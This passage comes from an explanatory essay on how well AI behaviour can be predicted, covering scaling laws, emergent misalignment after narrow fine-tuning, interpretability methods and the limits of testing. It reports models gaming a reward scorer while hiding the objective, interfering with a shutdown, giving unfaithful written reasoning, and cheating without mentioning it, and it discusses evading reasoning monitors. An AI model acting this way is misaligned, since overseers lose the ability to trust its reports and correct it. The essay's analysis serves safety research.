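where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to over 400 models in 2022 and estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. (A later reanalysis of their experiments gave somewhat different values.)

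With these values, a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text should have a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so using ten times as many weights and ten times as many tokens requires a hundred times the computation. The loss then falls to about 1.81, which means the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%.

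A company can fit the curve on small, cheap models and forecast the loss of a very expensive one before training it, which is design theory in the full sense. But customers don't buy a model for its loss, and the step from 14% to 16% may determine whether a model can do a useful job.

Researchers have tried to predict performance on particular tasks from the loss, with mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes that on some tasks larger models do worse, and on others performance falls and then recovers as models grow.

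Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the dispute over whether these "emergent abilities" are real. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the suddenness may come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the answer counts only if every token is right. The chance of a correct answer is then p²⁰:

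| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The left column improves steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A developer who tracked the left column would have anticipated the ability.

This improves forecasting, but only for tasks that someone has already thought of measuring. The change in the right column is also the one that matters to users and people worried about misuse. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), task performance remains hard to extrapolate even with carefully chosen measures. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows simple power laws in controlled experiments, but that later rounds of training can produce large differences between models that used similar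 amounts of computation.

*Small-Scale Experiments* also reports that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their size and architecture differ. A developer can therefore predict a model's abilities by studying an older one with the same loss. But the first model to reach a new, lower loss, which is the one people most want to know about, has no older equivalent to study.

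### A failure that surprised the experts

Scaling laws also leave out dispositions, meaning how a model tends to use its abilities. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of how wrong researchers' expectations about dispositions can be.

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 coding tasks. In each, a user asked for help with code, and the answer contained a security flaw that nobody mentioned. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harmfulness and removed the incoherent ones.

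The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, illegal advice and praise for Nazi ideology. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

To find the cause, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned control models on secure code, on examples that taught them to comply with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code but with the user openly asking for it, for instance to teach a class about security. None of these produced similar behaviour, so the flawed code alone could not be the explanation. The researchers suggest that the cause is the intent the examples seem to reveal. A programmer who secretly puts security flaws in a customer's code is malicious, and training may have pushed the model towards malice in general.

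Even lists of numbers could have this effect. The researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences, which gave them 14,927 examples with many numbers like 666. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences. It also became misaligned, mostly when the questions had a format similar to the training examples.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed before publication found the original result highly unexpected. This counts strongly against any claim that AI already has a design theory for conduct. Companies routinely fine-tune models on narrow tasks, and safety engineers need a theory that can predict, above all, whether this will turn a helpful assistant into a malicious one.

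The effect was nearly absent in the weaker models that Betley and colleagues tried, which suggests that testing a small model could miss the problem in a large one. But Turner and colleagues later produced it in models with only half a billion weights, using different training examples, so small models may be more informative than they first seemed. Betley and colleagues caution that their test questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

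### Could anyone have predicted it?

Eighteen months after the first report, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argued that the effect is predictable before the fine-tuning starts. When a model processes a text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. Li and colleagues took the original model's activations for the harmful training prompts and averaged them to get a central point c. For any new prompt with activations x, they calculated the distance

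d = 1 − (x · c) / (|x| |c|)

which is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. They then fine-tuned the models and scored their answers to 822 prompts from real chatbot users. The closer a prompt had been to the central point, the more harmful the answer was. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance put the prompts in exactly the right order and 0 would mean that it was useless. The same models before fine-tuning showed almost no such pattern (−0.07).

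Li and colleagues also rewrote the training examples in a different format, for instance by turning medical advice into code, while keeping the content the same. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average, so the effect depends heavily on the form of the examples. In a separate experiment, they tested the popular explanation that fine-tuning gives the model an evil personality. They told the original models to be evil, or showed them eight examples of evil answers. These models also gave harmful answers, but the harm did not consistently fall with distance from the central point, whereas after fine-tuning it did. Li and colleagues conclude that an evil personality cannot be the whole explanation.

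Work like this could become a design theory, but the result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Developers can use the distance to rank prompts by how badly a fine-tuned model will respond to them, but not to predict whether a new set of training examples will cause misalignment. The correlation is also for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate.

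When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question, the harmfulness of the answers changed a lot and the distance no longer predicted it. They found another measure that did better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. But they needed scores from the fine-tuned model to construct it, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to fine-tune.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports a compatible result, that activations from before the fine-tuning predict detailed alignment scores after it. But researchers still disagree about what the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes it as much more brittle than earlier work implied, and suggests that some of it may come from superficial features of the training examples and from how researchers test for it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge model,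 the threshold and the questions asked. Models with similar rates can also behave badly in quite different ways, so the figures of 20% and 50% are best read as rough.

Optimists can point out that scientists noticed a strange failure, reproduced it in many models and partly explained it within two years, and that the original experiments hurt nobody. Engineers also explained the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge after it happened. A pessimist would say the problem is that the explanation comes after the failure.

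### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is already forming, and propose calling it "learning mechanics". They stress that nothing about training is hidden, since researchers know the equations exactly, can record every weight at every step, and can repeat an experiment as often as they like, which few other sciences allow. They see the complexity of training as the obstacle to a theory.

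Their best example of a precise prediction concerns the size of the training step. Suppose the loss near its lowest point is a simple valley, L = ½aw², where w is a weight measured from the bottom and a is the steepness of the valley's curve. The slope is then aw, and each training step changes w as follows:

w → w − ηaw = (1 − ηa)w

If ηa is less than 2, the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1 and w shrinks towards the bottom. If ηa is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and w moves further and further from the bottom. Training should therefore be stable only where the curvature a is below 2/η, which is 200 when η is 0.01.

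In experiments on real networks, the largest curvature rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays near that value. Simon and colleagues explain that the valley's shape differs slightly from the simple one above, and that this difference pushes the weights back towards flatter ground whenever they start to overshoot. Newer work closely predicts the path of the weights. These results apply to training that uses all the data at every step, and nobody has fully extended them to the methods that companies use for large models.

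Theory has also saved companies money. The best learning rate, η, normally changes as a network gets wider, so developers had to search for it again, at great expense, for each wider network. Theorists worked out how to rescale the network's settings so that the best η stays nearly constant. Developers can now find it on a small model and use it on a large one.

The theory has other successes in simplified cases. Researchers can often calculate exactly how a network without nonlinear steps will learn, and they find that it learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns early. Models with different designs develop similar internal representations, which suggests that a theory of one may apply to others. However, how similar the representations look depends on how researchers compare them.

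Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents α and β in the scaling laws from the data and the architecture, so researchers have to measure them. Nobody has a general solvable model of a network with all its nonlinear parts, or an agreed mathematical definition of the "features" that networks learn. Simon and colleagues call the current understanding primitive, and describe the training and use of large models as "more alchemy than science". They expect a theory to settle their ten main open problems within about a decade.

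Even a complete theory of learning mechanics might not give safety engineers what they want. The theorists compare the study of deep learning to physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics corresponds to physics, while the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals corresponds to psychology, which they place furthest away. They hope that the physics will eventually support the other two, as knowledge of atoms supports medicine, but knowledge of atoms was not enough to predict that thalidomide causes birth defects.

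They also aim to predict the average case accurately rather than to guarantee anything about the worst case. Suppose a model gives a disastrous answer to one request in a million, with an error 10 units higher than usual. The average error rises by only 0.00001, too little to show up in any scaling law. A bridge designer with such a theory would know the average load and strength precisely, but not how much they vary, and so couldn't tell how often bridges would fall.

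### Watt before Carnot

In December 2017 the Google researcher Ali Rahimi caused controversy when he said that "machine learning has become alchemy" while accepting an award at NIPS, the main machine-learning conference (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers relied on tricks that worked for reasons nobody understood.

Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called this criticism insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He compared attacking machine learning for its lack of theory to criticising James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, the founder of thermodynamics. He added that the demand for theory had already done damage by leading researchers to neglect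 neural networks for over ten years in favour of methods with neater proofs.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded that alchemy is useful and speeds up progress. He wanted simple experiments and theorems so that people could explain to one another why things work. He said he was not asking for mathematics for its own sake.

LeCun is right that steam engines came before thermodynamics. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, Watt patented his improved version in 1769, and Carnot published his theory in 1824. Simon and colleagues make the same point, although they are arguing for more theory. But LeCun was defending a way of inventing things, and the same history has different implications for safety.

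Watt kept the steam in his engines at low pressure, partly because he thought high pressure was too dangerous. Richard Trevithick and others used high pressure because it made engines smaller and more powerful. One of Trevithick's boilers exploded at Greenwich in 1803 and killed several men, and he then added extra safety devices to his boilers. Boilers kept exploding for another century. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. Physicists had worked out the laws of thermodynamics by then, so that theory alone was not enough to make boilers safe.

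Thermodynamics explains how much work an engine can get out of heat. Whether a boiler bursts depends mostly on the strength of its shell. For a cylinder of radius r with a wall of thickness t and steam at pressure p, the stress in the wall is

σ = pr/t

In a boiler with a radius of 20 inches, a quarter-inch wall and steam at 100 pounds per square inch, the stress in the wall is 8,000 pounds per square inch. Wrought iron breaks at around 50,000, so the safety factor is about six. A designer could calculate this without Carnot's theory of heat engines, but he needed to know how strong his iron was when hot, how much of it had rusted away, and whether the safety valve worked.

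In the 1830s the US government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers exploded. Its researchers measured the strength of iron at different temperatures and disproved a popular theory that hot iron was splitting water into explosive gas. These were simple experiments of the kind Rahimi later asked for. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852 that required inspections and pressure tests on passenger steamboats. Rules for boilers on land took longer. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state adopted boiler rules two years later, and American engineers published their first national boiler code in the following decade.

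So the history supports LeCun on invention and partly supports optimists on safety. Engineers used partial knowledge, experiments, inspection and rules to make boilers much safer, without needing a complete theory of the steam engine. The controls that Betley and colleagues ran are a modern version of the Franklin Institute's work. But the rules followed the explosions, often by decades, and engineers could learn from each explosion only because it destroyed a single boat or factory and other people survived to investigate it.

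The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) likens cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. People trusted the Vigenère cipher for about three centuries because nobody they knew of could break it, until codebreakers found a general method in the nineteenth century. Those who relied on an old cipher might not find out that it had failed, because an enemy who could read their letters had no reason to tell them. Similarly, if a capable AI worked against its overseers, they might see no obvious failure to learn from.

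Byrnes compares the failure that pessimists fear most, which nobody would survive to study, to a nuclear bomb that might ignite the atmosphere. He says that testing a bomb a tenth of the size, and then one a fifth of the size, would not show that the full-sized bomb was safe. Physicists worried about igniting the atmosphere before the first nuclear test in 1945, but they dismissed the danger because they could calculate that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it.

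Manhattan Project physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere because they already understood nuclear reactions and how hot gas loses energy. AI developers would have no equations to start from if they wanted to rule out a comparable disaster. Optimists therefore have to argue either that AI has no threshold for such a disaster, or that smaller, survivable failures will show developers where it is.

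## How much can researchers now read inside a model?

Developers could also look for a dangerous flaw inside the model before it causes a failure. The company that trained a model has all its weights and can record every activation, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. In Llama 3.1 405B, each of the 126 layers outputs 16,384 numbers per token. That is about two million activations per token, or two billion for a thousand-token prompt, not counting the intermediate results inside each layer. Anyone who downloads the model and has enough computing power can record all of these numbers.

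None of these numbers is labelled with its meaning. Quanta Magazine compares having them to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron, but says they still don't provide an explanation or let anyone predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. Gyges argues in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that people understand the training code because they wrote it, but discover most of what training has put into the weights by trial and error. Gyges accepts that a language model is "just statistics", but says this tells us almost nothing about a particular model, just as knowing that rivers are water tells us almost nothing about a particular river.

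Some critics think AI companies exaggerate how mysterious their models are. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* accepts that the workings of the connected neurons are a real black box, but it explains both a model's unethical conduct in one situation and its ethical conduct in another by saying that a model responds to text by generating similar text. This explanation is probably right but limited, because it fits either outcome after the fact. Before anyone fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, the same principle would have suggested only that the model would write more insecure code.

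### The claim that the problem was solved

In November 2023, Andreessen Horowitz claimed in a letter to President Biden that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. A month later, Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, wrote in a statement to a US Senate forum that advances by the AI industry "have now solved this problem", but he did not name any of them (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023).

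Casado opposed restrictions on open-source AI, writing that thousands or even millions of people examine each line of open code, so they find its flaws quickly. That is partly true of a program like curl. But a downloadable model consists almost entirely of weights, and a million people could look through them without noticing anything wrong. Casado's argument applies to models only if somebody can explain the weights, so it depends on the black-box problem being solved.

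In one of the most publicised results of that autumn, Anthropic researchers broke down the activity of the 512 neurons in a tiny one-layer model into more than 4,000 features that were easier to interpret than the neurons themselves. This was an advance, but very far from explaining a commercial model.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was among the researchers who rejected the claim. *Lies and deception*, a 2024 article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, quotes him calling it "massively against the scientific consensus" and reports that Casado later retracted it. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, said he "hadn't proofread" it and called the statement "clearly incorrect". Yudkowsky and Soares document these admissions in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and add that, as far as they know, neither the firm nor any signatory has asked the two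 governments to correct the record. They also quote Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

### Finding a concept among the numbers

Interpretability researchers began with models that classify images. According to Amodei, they found single neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars, and could see how these were connected. A car neuron combined signs of wheels in the lower part of the image with other visual signals.

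Language models turned out to be harder to read. Some neurons stood for one word or idea, but most responded to several unrelated ones. The cause, which researchers call superposition, is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

Suppose a model has only two numbers in which to store three concepts. It can give each concept a direction, with the three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

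dates = (1, 0)
bridges = (−0.5, 0.87)
anger = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number is −0.5 for both bridges and anger, so a researcher cannot tell them apart from that number alone. To look for bridges, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number in the bridge direction and adds the results. The sum is about 1 if the text is about bridges, and about −0.5 if it is about dates or anger. If a text involves all three equally, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and the researcher cannot detect any of them. The method works because most texts involve only a few of the concepts a model knows. With thousands of numbers instead of two, a model can have a vast number of directions that barely interfere with one another.

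Researchers call such a direction a feature if it tracks a recognisable concept. They don't know the directions in advance, so they train a second, simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, to find them. It approximates each list of activations x as a sum of directions d, each with a strength f that is zero or positive:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts the directions and strengths to make this quantity small:

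|x − (f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ)|² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ)

The first part penalises errors in the approximation, and the second penalises using many features at once. The researchers choose λ to set the balance between the two. They also choose m, the number of features available. A different choice can split one feature into several or merge several into one, so the list of features depends partly on the researchers' settings.

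Researchers then collect the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and usually have another AI model describe what those texts have in common. Some features represent subtle concepts. Amodei mentions one for literal or figurative hedging or hesitation, and another for genres of music that express discontent.

### Testing an explanation by changing the numbers

A label based on examples is only a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing the activations. In the simplest test, they add some multiple of a feature's direction to the activations and see what the model writes. Anthropic did this with a feature that had responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The altered model, "Golden Gate Claude", brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Gyges reasonably takes this as strong evidence that the label was right.

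Activation patching helps locate where a model keeps a piece of knowledge. Nanda explained it to the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2025. A researcher asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays and records the activations. The researcher then asks the same question about Babe Ruth, but replaces the activations in one part of the model with those from the Jordan question. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries the information about who the player is or which sport he plays. Repeating this for each part gives a rough map of where the model keeps that information.

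Tracing a circuit, a group of features that work together, can show the steps between a question and its answer. Amodei reports that when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin". Anthropic's researchers tested this by replacing the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin should not have switched its answer to Sacramento.

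Transluce's repair of the 9.9 versus 9.11 mistake combined several of these steps. For each position in Llama 3.1 8B where an activation can appear, the researchers recorded which texts activated it most strongly. They then trained another AI to summarise these texts in English. The summaries served as labels for the positions, so the researchers could connect the mistake with dates and Bible verses. When they suppressed the activations linked to those topics, the model chose 9.9.

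The last step provides most of the evidence, because until then the researchers had only a plausible explanation. To be confident in it, they would also want to suppress some unrelated activations, such as those about cooking, and check that the mistake remains. This is because if the model was nearly undecided between the two answers, almost any disturbance might have changed its choice.

Even if the explanation is entirely right, it covers only one wrong answer and doesn't show how the model compares decimals when it answers correctly. Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes knowing something related to the meaning of millions of activations from knowing everything about one of them.

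### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

A successful change can also mislead researchers about what they have changed. Nanda cites an experiment in which David Bau's group edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked for directions to the tower, the edited model gave directions to Rome, so the edit had affected more than one memorised sentence.

Nanda compares the model's memory to a database, and says that the edit probably left the old record in place and added something like ten stronger ones that overrode it, even though the researchers seemed to have found the fact and replaced it. Later researchers found a symptom of this. If a user told the edited model that he loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, it answered "Rome".

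The distinction matters for safety because some developers want to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, before releasing a model's weights. Nanda thinks that current "unlearning" methods mostly suppress such knowledge. Someone with full control of the model can undo the suppression much more easily than they could reteach it the subject.

Other findings make such experiments harder to interpret. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers can sometimes alter a model's knowledge of a concept by editing one part of the model, even when there is strong evidence that the concept is stored in a different part. Models sometimes follow different procedures for slight variations of the same task. They can also contain many separate groups of components that do exactly the same thing, so a researcher who disables one group and sees no effect may wrongly conclude that it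 had no role.

### How much remains unexplained?

Amodei's 2025 essay makes the best-known case that the gap is closing. A year earlier, he writes, researchers could not trace the thoughts of a neural network or identify millions of concepts in one, but by 2025 they could do both. His example is Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model in which Anthropic found more than 30 million features.

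He also says that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of the total. The 30 million is also a generous count, because Anthropic's technical paper on the model reported that about 65% of the features in its largest set never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Some of those features may represent very rare concepts, but others may not represent any concept at all.

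In 2024, Leo Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI measured how much of GPT-4's behaviour a set of features explains, more directly than counting the features can. They replaced some of the model's activations with a reconstruction built from 16 million features. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation, so the features captured a lot but missed much of what the remaining training had added.

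Amodei says researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand, out of what he expects to be millions. Anthropic's researchers reported that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those, it captured only part of the calculation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the trace for a prompt of a few dozen words. Amodei says Anthropic is working on ways to find circuits automatically.

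An auditor may not need to understand most of a model to find what is wrong with it. Anthropic tested this in early 2025. One group trained a model to exploit known flaws in the scoring system used for its own training, and not to admit that this was its objective. For example, the model had learned that the system favoured recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four other teams then investigated the model without being told its objective, and three of them identified it. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the other three also had its weights and training data.

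This is encouraging, because most of the auditing teams found what the model had been trained to hide. But the training data included the documents that had taught the model about the scoring flaws, so their success wasn't due to interpretability alone. Amodei says only that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor of a new commercial model doesn't know whether there is and has to decide when to stop looking.

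Anthropic has since used these methods on models it was about to release. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, researchers looked for features that had grown stronger during the later stages of training. Some of the largest increases were in features related to fake or suspicious situations. Suppressing such features, which requires access to the model's internals, made the model misbehave more often in some of their tests.

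Amodei wants to go further and give models a "brain scan" that is likely to detect a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Such scans would also have commercial uses. He notes that lenders must by law explain their mortgage decisions, so they cannot use models that nobody can explain.

His goal for Anthropic, to reliably detect most problems by 2027, still looks ambitious. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Axios reported that AI developers still did not know exactly how their models think, or what the models can do when they work on their own alongside other AI agents. In the same article, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger warned that alignment audits were getting harder. It seems most likely that researchers have made real progress over the past two years but have still fallen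 behind because the models have changed faster.

### Can a scan rule out deception?

Nanda, who runs one of the leading interpretability teams, has become less ambitious about the field. He once hoped that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models. By July 2025, he thought that this effort probably wouldn't succeed, and that no field of safety research should be expected to prove that a model is not deceptive. He now thinks interpretability has a high chance of being a "medium big deal".

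Part of the reason is that simple tools have often beaten complicated ones. Sparse autoencoders were the field's biggest bet, and they disappointed Nanda, while a much older method called a probe did better than expected. To build a probe, a researcher collects harmful and harmless requests, records the model's activations x for each, and finds a list of numbers w and a constant b such that the score

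s = w · x + b

is above zero for the harmful requests and below zero for the harmless ones. Calculating s for a new request takes almost no time, so a company can do it for every user. But the researcher needs labelled examples. For harmful requests these are easy to write, whereas for deception somebody needs cases in which the model was really trying to deceive, and has to be able to tell them apart from honest mistakes and role-play.

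Nanda hopes to detect perhaps 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time. Wiblin pointed out that deception might be in the part nobody understands, and that a new model might deceive in a way that leaves different traces from those of earlier models. In response, Nanda proposed combining several imperfect safeguards.

Bayes' theorem shows what an imperfect scan is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and a scan would catch a deceptive model nine times in ten and wrongly accuse an honest one once in twenty. If the scan finds nothing, the chance that the model is deceptive is

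(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%

A fall from 10% to 1.2% would greatly help a company decide how closely to supervise a model. But it would not satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, who think one undetected failure in a superintelligence could kill everyone.

The larger problem is how researchers would arrive at the figure of nine in ten. Drug developers can measure how often a blood test detects a disease because they can find patients known to have it. AI researchers can test detection on models in which they have planted a deceptive tendency, but a planted tendency may be easier to detect than one that arose by itself. Amodei similarly points out that nobody has caught a model thinking about seeking power in real use, but that researchers have lacked the tools to do so.

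Retraining a model in response to a scan can also make the scan less reliable. Amodei compares scanning a model to repeating a patient's MRI to see whether a drug is working. But a company that keeps retraining a model until the scan finds nothing may either fix the problem or make it undetectable to the scan, whereas an MRI doesn't change how a tumour looks. The company could guard against this by leaving some of its methods out of training and using them as an independent check at the end.

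### Reading the written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without special tools. Nanda finds this extraordinarily convenient. Researchers had feared that AI systems would think in an inscrutable way, but these models think partly in English.

The usual design of models gives researchers a reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. Each token goes through a fixed number of layers, and the last layer's results can return to the first only through the token the model writes. On a problem that takes many steps, the model therefore has to write down at least some of its working.

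Nanda's team investigated reports that models would resist being shut down. In the experiment, a model had to solve ten maths problems but learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes interfered with the shutdown. One of Nanda's colleagues read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused about its instructions. It had reasoned that it could not complete the problems if it was switched off, or that the strange shutdown script might be the real puzzle.

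Nanda's team then tested this explanation by changing the prompt, without needing to look at the model's activations. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the task, it stopped resisting. It also didn't resist when they said that they would delete it afterwards and replace it with a better model, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. Nanda says he was wrong to suspect that the resistance was real.

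However, a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the calculation behind its answer. In a study Nanda helped with, researchers asked models to compare the atomic numbers of magnesium and aluminium, then asked again with the elements in the opposite order. The models sometimes gave contradictory answers. In each case they wrote an argument for the answer they gave and never mentioned that the order had influenced it.

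Gyges describes a similar mismatch in arithmetic. Language models seem to represent numbers partly as positions on circles and to add them by rotation. To add 73 and 37 on a circle with ten positions, a model would start at 3 and move seven places to 0, the last digit of the answer. On a circle with a hundred positions, it would start at 73 and move 37 places to 10. Combined with a rough estimate that the total is a little over a hundred, this would give 110. But when a model is asked how it did the sum, its answer describes carrying the digits, the method taught in school.

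Nanda thinks a company that monitors a model's written reasoning needs to know whether the model could plan and carry out something like sabotage or an escape without revealing it there, not whether the reasoning is completely accurate. Hiding a difficult plan would be hard. This seems right for now, although monitoring gives no protection against harmful acts that are simple enough to need no written plan.

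He also warned that this advantage is fragile. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a model penalised for writing about its intention to cheat learned to cheat without mentioning it. Companies can avoid that mistake, but other kinds of training may also make the writing less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become less monitorable. If this continues, developers will depend more on the far less mature methods that read activations.

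### Does full access make up for the missing explanation?

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope draw a much more optimistic conclusion from the fact that nothing in a model is hidden. They call models "white boxes" because developers can read and change everything in them at almost no cost. Parents, teachers and governments influence people without this access, and most people still turn out reasonably well. Training also uses the access directly, since gradient descent adjusts every weight according to its effect on the error, even if nobody knows what the weight means.

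Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over neuroscientists. Nanda points out that they can change a few neurons in a model and rerun it under otherwise identical conditions thousands of times in an afternoon, which is impossible with a human brain. Organisations can't be rerun either, so nobody can replay a board meeting with one director's opinion changed to see whether the company would still have made the same decision.

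Yudkowsky and Soares reply that neuroscientists still know more about AI researchers' brains than AI researchers know about their models, and conclude that interpretability must be hard. That may be true, but their own figures suggest the gap could instead reflect how little effort has gone into the field. They guess that in early 2025, interpretability had about 0.1% as many people as the work on making AI more capable, and 0.01% as much funding. Nanda puts the field at a couple of hundred people, while neuroscience has had many thousands for decades. The comparison is evidence that researchers have understood little so far, but it doesn't show how much they could understand with more effort.

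In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that language models are hard to understand mostly because of their subject matter, rather than because they are "giant inscrutable matrices", as people often complain. He reasons that any system that predicts human writing equally well would have to represent almost everything people write about, and so would be hard to understand whatever it was made of. He also points out that every known general intelligence, including the human brain, consists of huge numbers of simple connected units. He thinks a language model is about the easiest of these systems to study, because its calculations happen in a fixed order, while neurons fire at irregular times, and because its connection strengths are stored as numbers that anyone can copy.

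If he is right, developers who wait for a more transparent kind of AI may never get one. The University of Chicago statistician Bryon Aragam disagrees. Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* quotes him as saying that people can build the biggest and deepest network they like "and still have interpretability baked in from the beginning". Someone could settle this by building such a network and showing that it performs as well as the best conventional models, but nobody has done so yet.

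Gyges raises the possibility that explaining how a model works is impossible. If training produced a perfectly efficient model, any explanation of it would be at least as long as the model itself, which is too long for anyone to hold in mind. Present models are clearly not perfectly efficient, since they contain groups of components that duplicate one another's work. Even a very efficient model might have a few properties that people could describe briefly, such as whether it was trying to deceive them, just as a doctor can measure a fever without describing every cell.

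1a3orn compares people who despair of understanding a model's matrices to an astronomer in 1600 who despaired of understanding Tycho Brahe's enormous tables of planetary positions. Kepler soon found his laws of planetary motion in those tables. The comparison is a fair warning against calling anything inscrutable, but the planets kept moving in the same way while Kepler studied them, whereas interpretability researchers get a new and larger model every few months.

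He also argues that understanding should enable control, and cites the edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome as evidence that researchers were making progress. Nanda's later account of that edit shows that people can also gain some control without understanding. An engineer who strengthens one girder of a bridge can calculate how the change will affect the others. The researchers who edited the model got the directions to Rome they wanted, but they had no way to calculate that the edit would also affect what the model said about Obama's birthplace.

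## Does a passed test mean as much for AI as for a drug or a bridge?

Developers who can't calculate how a change will affect a model can still test the model, and AI companies do this before every major release. The results apply to later use only if the test conditions resemble the conditions of use and the model behaves as it would if it weren't being tested.

Engineers and doctors also assume that test conditions resemble real use and that what they test behaves the same when nobody is testing it. They don't have to worry about the second assumption, since a girder holds up equally well under an inspector's lorry and any other lorry of the same weight. AI developers find it harder to make tests resemble real use, and they can no longer take the second assumption for granted.

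### What a million clean runs show

A developer who runs a model n times without a failure can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which also limits what a drug trial can show. After a million runs without a failure, the upper limit is about three failures in a million, far lower than any drug trial can establish. But companies' models answer billions of queries a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of three in a million would mean 3,000 failures a day.

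Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. People can tolerate 3,000 bad recipes a day, but not 3,000 sets of working instructions for a nerve agent. To show that a model fails less than once a day at that volume, the developer would need about three billion test runs without a failure, and would have to check every answer.

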